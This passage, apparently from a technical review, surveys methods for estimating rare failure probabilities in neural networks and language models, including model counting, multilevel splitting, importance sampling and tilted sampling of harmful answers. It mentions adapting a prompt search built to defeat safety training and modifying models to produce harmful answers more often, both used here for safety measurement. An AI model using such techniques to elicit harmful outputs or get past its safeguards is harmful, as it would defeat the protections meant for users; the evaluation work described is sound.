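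BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ in a direct comparison, which also tested NPAQ's accuracy. NPAQ's estimates are guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count at least 80% of the time, but 89 of 115 (77%) were. This shortfall could easily be chance, because an estimator that is right exactly 80% of the time would get 92 out of 115 on average, give or take about four. The 26 misses are still surprising, because ApproxMC's errors on other benchmarks are typically a few percent.

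Either program could contain the error. For one network, Zhang and colleagues report that on average 97% of the inputs within four pixel flips of an image were misclassified. But in their search for safe distances, the share was 3% or less for several of the ten images, so the 97% average can't be right. Neither program produced a record that would let someone else find the error.

### Certified counts

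Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the certificates for ApproxMC to binarized networks. Their main change was to have the solver store each neuron as a single threshold instead of translating it into clauses. For each neuron, the solver counts how many inputs are true and how many are still undecided. The neuron's output must be true if the true inputs reach the threshold k, and false if the true and undecided inputs together fall short of k. The solver can also use a known output to infer the remaining inputs.

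This makes the solver faster, but its larger benefit is shorter certificates. A certificate has to list the value of every variable in each solution, and the clause version of a network has an enormous number of extra variables that only describe sorting circuits.

Yang and colleagues ran both versions on NPAQ's 960 robustness problems, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds per program.

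| | Clauses | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, with a certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Certificate confirmed | 41 (4%) | 827 (86%) |

On the problems that both versions certified, the new one was on average 218 times faster. That average covers at most 41 problems, because the older version certified only 41. Producing certificates slightly reduced the number of problems the new counter finished, from 868 to 832.

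In 125 of the 960 problems, no allowed change causes a misclassification, so p is exactly zero. The new solver proved this for all 125, and a formally verified checker confirmed 124 of the proofs.

Certification also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver rewrote the neuron's threshold in terms of the opposite input values but didn't update its list of values to watch for. It then derived false conclusions about the network. Yang and colleagues noticed the bug when they ran their benchmarks through the certification tools, and they say that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding it.

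These 960 problems are the same ones a tester could settle by running the network on every allowed input. The advance is therefore in trust and speed, and the experiments don't yet include a certified tail estimate that simpler methods couldn't have produced.

### Counting in ordinary networks

Most neural networks have decimal weights and many possible activation values. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) counted failures in such networks without turning the networks into clauses. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, like #SAT.

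Their exact method starts with a box that contains all the allowed inputs and uses an existing verification program to check whether the box contains a failure and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each part, until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The sizes of the unsafe boxes add up to the number of failing inputs. In a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs fail, or 87.7%. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the method took more than three hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

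The approximate version, CountingProVe, resembles hashing but cuts boxes instead of adding XORs. It samples some failures, cuts the box at their median along one dimension, and keeps one side at random. After repeating this s times, it counts the failures in the remaining box exactly and multiplies the count by 2ˢ. Each failure has a 2⁻ˢ chance of being in that box, so the estimate is correct on average even if the cuts split the failures unevenly.

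To get a lower bound, CountingProVe divides each result by 2^β and takes the smallest of t runs. By Markov's inequality, a single run exceeds the true value with probability at most 2^(−β), so all t runs exceed it with probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives an error probability of at most 2^(−7) and a confidence of just over 99%. For an upper bound on failures, they computed a lower bound on the share of safe inputs and subtracted it from 1.

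That upper bound is of little use for rare failures. Even if every input is safe, each run gives a safe share of 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.4%. A smaller β lowers this bound but requires more runs for the same confidence. With βt fixed at 7, the bound is about 4.9/t, the same as t clean random samples would give at that confidence. Certifying a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take about five billion runs, each requiring far more computation than a single random test.

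The largest networks tested came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. For one of them, CountingProVe put the violation rate of a safety rule between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Testing about 13,000 random inputs would take well under a second and, by Hoeffding's inequality, give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence.

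### Splitting on image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the gradually rising score that splitting needs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines the score as the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the right class. The network misclassifies the image when the score reaches zero.

Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 particles and set each new level at the score that the top 10% reached. They then moved every particle by small random steps, in some runs 1,000 times or more. At 1,000 moves per particle, each level takes ten million network evaluations. The program adjusted the step size so that it accepted about 23% of the moves. Because the program would never finish if p were zero, it stopped and returned zero once the running estimate fell below a chosen minimum.

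Their best test used a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties for this network and formally verified that 172 could be violated and the rest could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a zero probability of violation for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight properties with the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

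Formal verification confirms which probabilities are zero, but not how large the others are. Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling, and the two agreed closely wherever plain sampling was accurate. But even 10 billion samples give 10% accuracy only down to p = 10⁻⁸, so this comparison cannot check much smaller estimates. A more detailed study of bias covered only properties with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. In that study, discarding only half of the particles at each level gave noticeably biased estimates unless the particles made many moves.

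The researchers then estimated how often random changes to an image, up to a set size per pixel, cause larger networks to misclassify it. For an MNIST network, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy. A network for small color photographs, with about four times as many inputs, needed more moves. For the largest network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters, memory limited the method to 300 particles, but its estimates took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with those from an hour of plain sampling. That comparison used five million samples, so it does not test the method's accuracy for probabilities much below one in a million.

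In a final experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier through training meant to make it more robust, with a minimum probability of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Probabilities this small can arise easily in images with many pixels. If the failures fill a box 27% narrower than the allowed region along each of the image's 784 pixels, their probability is about 0.727⁷⁸⁴, or e⁻²⁵⁰. A tiny p therefore doesn't mean that failures are hard for an attacker to find. Webb and colleagues say their method may be unsuitable when an effective adversary chooses the inputs.

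The repeated runs agreed so closely that the error bars are barely visible in most of the plots. But runs can also agree when they all miss the same failure region, as in the hidden-trigger example. Baluta and colleagues make the related criticism that the method has no provable error bound.

### Testing against a threshold

For testers who only need to know whether a failure rate is acceptable, PROVERO (Baluta and others, 2021) tests whether the rate is below a chosen threshold instead of estimating it. With plain sampling, distinguishing a rate of θ from 2θ with at most a 5% chance of error either way takes about 16/θ random inputs. That is 1,600 inputs for a threshold of 1% and 16 billion for 10⁻⁹. Network size affects only the time per input, so such tests suit large networks with fairly common failures.

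The table compares the main results. When a study covers a finite set of inputs, the smallest possible nonzero p is one divided by the number of inputs.

| Work | Largest network | Failure probabilities | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluta and colleagues (NPAQ) | 51,410 parameters, binarized | 0.15% to 70% for trojans | Within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence |
| Yang and colleagues | The same networks | Zero, or at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | The same, with confirmed certificates for 86% of problems |
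| Zhang and colleagues (BDD4BNN) | About 47,000 weights, binarized | Zero, or at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Exact count, no certificate |
| Marzari and colleagues | About 13,000 parameters | 0.45% to 96% | Interval with 99% confidence |
| Webb and colleagues | About 2 million parameters | Down to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ on a smaller network, with checks only above about 10⁻⁸ | None on the size of p |

Marzari and colleagues point out that a developer can't count an ordinary network's failures by binarizing it and counting the failures of the simpler version, because an input that makes one version fail need not make the other fail. Yang and colleagues suggest extending their certificates to large binarized vision and language models, and to quantized networks, which store each weight in a few bits instead of one. Many deployed models are quantized, so a count for such a network could apply directly to the model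 in use.

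## How accurate are rare-event estimates when the input to a language model is random?

On a benchmark of small language models where the true probabilities are known, rare-event estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes by thousands. Two papers that use this benchmark seem to disagree about which method is best, mostly because they score the estimates differently.

### A benchmark with known answers

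Wu and Hilton built the benchmark on three language models with one, two and four layers. Even the largest has only about 13 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. For each input x, a model gives every token i in its vocabulary of 48,262 a score Mᵢ(x), called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest one. The "failure" is harmless: the model outputs a particular target token t, such as "tree". The quantity to estimate is

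p = Pr[Mₜ(x) is the highest logit], with x drawn from D.

The eight input distributions include random hexadecimal digits, random English words, and "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In each distribution, the tokens at different positions are independent, so the probability of an input is the product D(x) = D₁(x₁) · D₂(x₂) · … · D_k(x_k).

Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to get the true token probabilities. For each model and distribution, they then randomly picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except that two models had too few such tokens on the hexadecimal distribution. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. With that many calls, a token with probability 10⁻⁷ has less than a 1% chance of appearing in plain sampling.

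The reference values are themselves estimates from 2³² samples. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in that many samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the error is 5%. Both errors are small compared with those of the methods.

### Two importance samplers

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but makes tokens that favor the target more common. At position i, the proposal gives token v a probability

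qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The score sᵢ(v) is an estimate of how much token v at position i raises the target's logit. It comes from the gradient, the slope of the logit with respect to the input, averaged over inputs from the proposal. The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves away from D. With T = 1, a token that raises the target's logit by 3 becomes about 20 times as common relative to one that leaves it unchanged. The importance weight of an input is the product of Dᵢ/qᵢ over all positions.

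ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens are the same, no single token makes the target more likely, so the proposal stays close to D.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead:

q(x) = D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no direct way to sample from this distribution, so MHIS uses a Markov chain. At each step, the chain picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token. Wu and Hilton adapted this proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. An input's weight is Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T), so MHIS must also estimate Z.

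In both methods, a low temperature makes the target more common among the samples but may concentrate them on a small part of the inputs that produce it. Hilton contrasts this with adversarial training, where finding a few bad inputs is enough.

### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and extrapolate to activations that would produce the target. They don't need to find any input that produces it.

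Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler method. It subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit to get a margin for each sampled input, fits a bell curve to these margins, and computes the chance that the margin reaches zero. If the margins average −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton included GLD as a baseline and used a slightly different formula for the tail.

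Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) assumes less about the shape of the distribution:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes the logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
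4. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along that direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. QLD can compute the estimate without testing each combination. For a given b, each rival token sets a linear condition on the length of a, so the lengths that satisfy every condition form an interval. QLD then uses a sorted list of the recorded lengths to count how many fall inside it.

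QLD's estimate is right only if a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose one input in 100 makes both a and b large, +10 or −10 with independent signs, and all other inputs leave both small. Then a and b are uncorrelated, and both are +10 for one input in 400. After QLD recombines them, both are +10 in only one combination in 40,000, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. If a and b are never large together, QLD can overestimate instead, because recombining them creates activations that no input produces. Taking more samples doesn't correct either error.

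### Importance sampling wins after a correction

The ratio-based loss that Wu and Hilton use to score estimates is the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for an exact estimate and larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimizes the expected loss by reporting their expected value of p.

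An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transform each estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They choose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution to minimize the loss. When they score a token, they fit the constants on the other tokens only.

On these corrected scores, both importance samplers beat QLD, which beats GLD. GLD is barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is also the best that plain sampling can do after the correction. ITGIS does better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, suggests this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and depend more on interactions between tokens. It adds that more advanced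 samplers might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. Results vary a good deal between distributions.

The correction can hide a serious failure. A method could be exactly right for every token with probability above 10⁻⁷ and return zero for every token below it. Its uncorrected loss would be infinite. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, adding b = 2 × 10⁻⁸ to every estimate brings the average loss down to about 0.4, compared with 2.4 for the best constant estimate. The method still gives no information about how the rare tokens differ from each other, and the value that replaces its zeros comes from the true probabilities, which a tester facing a real failure doesn't have.

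### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the benchmark with a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which moves the particles through the model's activations instead of through text. Activations vary continuously, so the particles can take small steps. A particle's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the particle succeeds when its score reaches zero.

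The method starts 2,000 particles at whitened activations from real inputs. At each level it keeps the top 40%, refills the population, and moves every particle 900 times. It takes about 23 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. Each move needs only the last step of the model's computation, because the particle already represents the output of all the layers.

The moves must preserve some distribution, and there is no formula for the distribution of a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu substitute a fitted distribution, which they call a prior. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. Such a coordinate exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws, whereas a normal one does so about once in a billion. From a position u, the method proposes

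u′ = u + h · ∇ln π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the density of the prior, h is the step size and ξ is random normal noise. The gradient term pulls the particle back toward typical activations, and the usual acceptance rule preserves the prior above the current level.

GA-AMLS therefore estimates the probability of the target under the prior, not under D. Even with unlimited particles and moves, these two probabilities would still differ. Some activations the particles reach may not correspond to any text.

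Parulekar and Liu tested how much the prior matters by varying its tails for 12 tokens from each of three input distributions on the two-layer model. For hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal prior, compared with 50% with a Student's t prior with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and none with three. Changing the tails had much less effect for the other two distributions. A prior in which the coordinates tend to be large together also removed the remaining 8%, but that 8% was only one of the 12 tokens.

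The moves seem to work well. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the particles' scores stopped depending on their earlier values within about 9 to 13 moves, far fewer than the 900 available. A mismatch between the prior and the real activations is therefore a more likely cause of the worst errors than the moves.

Repeating a run doesn't reveal this mismatch. Over five runs per token, the estimates for a given token typically varied by about 25% or less with both GA-AMLS and QLD. But across tokens, the standard deviation of the error corresponded to a factor of 5 to about 1,000 for GA-AMLS and 4 to about 60 for QLD. The upper end for GA-AMLS is partly due to tokens that Parulekar and Liu added because the method had badly underestimated their probabilities.

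GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. It needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per target. By a rough calculation, running it on all 256 targets of one distribution takes perhaps half as much arithmetic as the 4.3 billion plain samples, which gave reference values for every token at once. GA-AMLS therefore saves little computation on the single-token events in this benchmark unless the tester needs estimates for only a few targets.

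### A loss that can score zero

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score the estimates as they are, without a correction based on the true probabilities. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up a penalty over every probability between the true value p and the estimate p̂. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) penalizes errors near zero more heavily, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of p̂ to p, so tokens of different rarity count about equally. An optional extra factor gives the rarest tokens more weight.

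With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With ε = 0 and α = 1.5, the integral works out to

2(√r + 1/√r − 2), where r = p̂/p.

This formula gives the same result for r and 1/r, so an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive the same penalty. The penalty is 3.0 for a factor of 10 and 16.2 for a factor of 100.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when a method returns zero. With Parulekar and Liu's value of 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5, the penalty for returning zero is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹, and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. These penalties depend heavily on ε, and most would roughly double if ε were four times smaller. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε by four orders of magnitude, the losses of the importance samplers changed steeply, but the result of the comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS stayed the same across almost the whole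 range.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

On uncorrected estimates, the importance samplers come last. The table shows the average SPB loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
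| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |

ITGIS and MHIS often find no input that produces the target, so they return zero. Wu and Hilton's correction replaces these zeros with a reasonable value, whereas the SPB loss penalizes them in full. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat QLD as the strongest existing method, although Wu and Hilton ranked it below both samplers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that made the search for the shortest vector reject some valid solutions, and QLD's scores improved.

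The papers' results are more similar than their rankings suggest. In the uncorrected scores, ITGIS also does better than MHIS on the one-layer model and worse on the four-layer model.

The uncorrected scores matter for a safety claim because they show whether a tester could use a method's estimates as they stand. The corrected scores show whether the estimates contain information that someone with the right answers could extract. A tester without those answers could make a similar correction by fitting it on tokens common enough to measure and applying it to the rare ones. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for much the same reason.

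Whether QLD or GA-AMLS performs better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, but at α = 2, QLD has the lower loss in all 24. QLD tends to overestimate, by a factor of a few hundred in many of the combinations, while GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low.

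Changing α can reverse which method has the lower loss. Suppose method A overestimates every probability by a factor of 400, while method B is exact for 99 tokens out of 100 but underestimates the last by a factor of 10,000. At α = 1.5, A's average loss is 36 and B's is 2. At α = 2, A's average loss is 5 and B's is 100, because of the one token that B underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, which would favor overestimates even more. That makes sense if a false alarm does little harm. But an estimate several hundred times too high could make a developer reject a safe model or stop trusting the test, and QLD is not guaranteed to overestimate. Its average of 2,020 on the two-layer model comes mainly from severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs.

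Which method is more accurate also depends on how rare the target token is. For the rarest targets, which appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference samples, GA-AMLS had a much lower loss than QLD at α = 1.5 on all three models. For targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models. GA-AMLS kept its advantage among targets that appeared 50 to 200 times, so noise in the reference values doesn't explain its advantage in the tail.

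None of the uncorrected averages is good in absolute terms. Every target has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a tester who always guessed 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, the loss from that guess would never exceed 16.2, which is below every average in the table. At α = 2, the loss from always guessing 10⁻⁶ would never exceed 6.7, also below every average. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the guesser knows the range in advance and a few terrible estimates can dominate an average. Still, a method with a higher average loss than a fixed guess isn't ready to provide the probability estimate in a safety claim.

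### Tiny models, random tokens and single words

All of these results come from models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the errors of GA-AMLS, or the fit of its prior, would be similar in models of modern size.

The inputs also differ from real prompts, in which each word depends on the others. ITGIS is defined only for independent tokens, and MHIS relies on them for efficient sampling. QLD, GLD and, in principle, GA-AMLS work with any distribution a tester can sample from, because they use only recorded activations. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a form of splitting in a more realistic setting, to estimate how often conversations violate a safety policy when a chosen fraction of users is adversarial. It learns its intermediate levels from the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier.

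The single-token failures are the most artificial part of the benchmark. The Alignment Research Center points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it. Harmful behavior usually takes many tokens, and often several actions. A judge model that ends its verdict with "yes" or "no" would turn a long harmful answer into a single-token event, but the estimate would then have to cover both models and all the text passed between them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) simplifies the problem differently, by fixing the input and letting only the output vary.

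## How accurate are they when the prompt is fixed and the output is random?

For harmful answers to a fixed prompt, importance sampling has generally agreed with brute-force sampling down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Below that level, it has been checked only on small models and mostly harmless events. In an independent comparison, the same method did worse than plain sampling probably would have.

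### Exact weights for whole answers

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer x = (x₁, …, x_L) is the product

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1)).

If the proposal q is also a language model, q(x) is a product of token probabilities, just as P(x) is, so the tester can compute the importance weight P(x)/q(x) exactly. Unlike MHIS, this doesn't require estimating an unknown constant. The tester gets P(x) by running the original model over each answer the proposal model has written.

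The drawback is that the weight is a product of L ratios, one per token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that even modest differences at single tokens can compound into very uneven weights over a long answer. As a rough model, suppose half of the proposal's answers are harmful, and the logarithm of a harmful answer's weight is normally distributed with variance Ls², where s is the typical variation per token. The relative variance of one draw is then 2e^(Ls²) − 1. With s = 0.1, meaning the ratios vary by about 10% from token to token, reaching a 10% relative error takes about 440 draws for answers of 100 tokens, 30,000 for 500 tokens and 4.4 million for 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling needs a million draws for the same error at p = 10⁻⁴, whatever the length.

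Angell and colleagues limit this growth by having the proposal model generate only the beginning of an answer and the original model generate the rest. Every later token has a ratio of exactly 1, so only the beginning affects the weight. This works best when the first few words largely determine whether the model will refuse.

### Asking 313 questions 10,000 times

The models in the experiment have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer.

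| Model | One answer, most likely tokens | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed. Qwen's risk is apparently concentrated in fewer requests.

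To estimate these risks with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues modify each model to make harmful answers more likely, then mix it with the original. They use about a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the modification, the mixing share and the point at which to switch between the two models, with a version of the cross-entropy method. They then use one proposal distribution per model for all 313 requests.

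With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to the brute-force values from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, plain sampling with 500 answers would find no harmful answer 95% of the time. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to build the proposal and run two models.

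The researchers also tested two kinds of misbehavior that can follow an innocent question: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For each, they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model judge the answers. An answer counted only if it was also coherent. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. Everyday questions would have been a more realistic test, but they cause these behaviors too rarely to check the estimates by brute force.

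### Where brute force runs out

A reference value from 10,000 samples is itself uncertain. Ten harmful answers give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. One harmful answer gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, with an interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. So at 10⁻⁴, the level the importance sampler reached with 500 samples, the reference could easily be wrong by a factor of five, possibly much more.

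Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 sampled. This removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, but 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison is least informative about the safest models. It also distorts the comparison near the smallest risks that 10,000 samples can detect. A request with a true risk of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of staying in. If it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

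The method still gives estimates far below this limit. For one request, the estimated risk was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Checking the first figure by plain sampling would require more than a trillion answers. The zero most likely means only that none of the sampled answers was harmful.

Rewording a request can change the estimate enormously. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For the request above, the highest estimate among the paraphrases was 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Phi-4, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording, and 0.14 for Qwen. The experiment doesn't show whether the wording matters that much or the estimates for the original wording are far too low because the proposal missed the more likely kinds of harmful answer.

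Plain sampling supports the high estimates. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases produced at least one harmful answer. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen. The researchers also use the estimates to forecast the worst risk among requests they haven't tested.

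### Tilted distributions

Dorman and colleagues don't need a modified model. They sample from tilted versions of the original distribution,

P_λ(x) = P(x) · e^(λS(x)) / Z(λ),

where S(x) is a score and a positive λ makes high scores more common. For a standard normal number with S(x) = x, a tilt of 6 gives exactly the bell curve centered at 6 from the earlier example, with Z(6) = e¹⁸. For text, as with MHIS, Z is unknown and there is no direct way to draw samples.

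They therefore use the cut-and-rewrite Markov chain mentioned earlier, which physicists call transition path sampling. The original model writes each new ending, and the chain accepts it with probability

min(1, e^(λ(S_new − S_old))).

The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the same model generated the new ending. The tester therefore needs only the text and its score. The method can work without access to weights or token probabilities, as long as the tester can have the model continue a partial answer.

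A single tilt covers only part of the range of scores, so the researchers pool samples from many tilts with MBAR, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. MBAR treats all the samples as draws from one mixture. If a share αⱼ of them comes from tilt λⱼ, the importance weight of a text is

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ · e^(λⱼS(x)) / Z(λⱼ)].

The constants Z(λⱼ) are unknown, but each must equal the average of w(x) · e^(λⱼS(x)) over the pooled samples, which gives one equation per constant. MBAR solves the equations together, using the fact that Z(0) = 1. Neighboring tilts must have some scores in common, or the ratio of their constants can't be determined. If two tilts both produce scores between 3 and 4, for example, comparing how often each does so gives the ratio.

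Dorman and colleagues applied this to TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories. The model continued a fixed opening by 100 tokens, and they used two scores. The first was a readability index, on which high values mean the text is hard to read, which is undesirable in a children's story. The second was the logarithm of the text's probability. For each score, they ran chains toward both ends of the range through ten increasingly strong tilts, discarded the first 10% of each chain, and dropped any tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much.

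For comparison, direct sampling with about the same number of tokens produced 4.2 million stories, so the smallest nonzero frequency it could measure was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The pooled samples gave estimates for scores that were orders of magnitude rarer than that.

They computed 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains with replacement and repeating the analysis 100 times. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than those from direct sampling. But when they doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value, and the changes were often about half the width of the interval. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. As with repeated splitting runs, the intervals don't reflect any error that all the chains share.

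Chains with strong tilts also tended to get stuck. The hardest texts to read were often one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like them appears in the training stories. Almost any new ending would score lower, so the chain rejected it.

Each score took about 400 million tokens. Google reported processing more than 10¹⁵ tokens a month in 2025, so this is about one second of its traffic. But each score covers only one prompt, and scoring all 313 harmful requests this way would take about 125 billion tokens per model.

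Like splitting, tilting needs a score that rises gradually. For a judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend tilting on a substitute score with many possible values, such as a count of suspicious words. In *Iterative Unalignment*'s tests on events with verified probabilities, the sampler found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. The paper's explanation is that small changes to a text rarely lead to an isolated group of failures.

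### Bounds from both sides

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that can give an upper bound as well as an estimate. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial answers in parallel and copies the ones that seem likely to end in failure. It identifies them with a twist function, a learned estimate of the probability of failure given the answer so far.

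After each new token, a partial answer's weight is the token's probability ratio times the factor by which the guess has changed. Copies of answers with high weights tend to replace answers with low weights. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the guess. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of p, however poor the twist function is. A perfect twist function would make the estimate exact, but its value before the first token would be p itself.

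The simplest case of the bounds uses one answer and no copying. Let q* be the model's output distribution restricted to failures, as before. A harmful answer then has weight w(x) = p · q*(x)/q(x). If x is a draw from q*, the average logarithm of its weight is

ln p + KL(q*‖q),

which is at least ln p. If x comes from q instead, the average is ln p − KL(q‖q*), which is at most ln p. Larger populations bring the two bounds closer together. The lower bound is useful only if practically every run finds a failure, because a run without one contributes the logarithm of zero.

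The upper bound needs an exact sample from q*, meaning a failure drawn in proportion to its probability under the original model. Such a sample can expose a failure region that the proposal misses. In the earlier example with two failure regions, an exact sample has a 35% chance of coming from the region that the proposal missed, and its weight would then be about 10²⁴. By Markov's inequality, if x is an exact sample, p is at most 20 · w(x) with at least 95% confidence.

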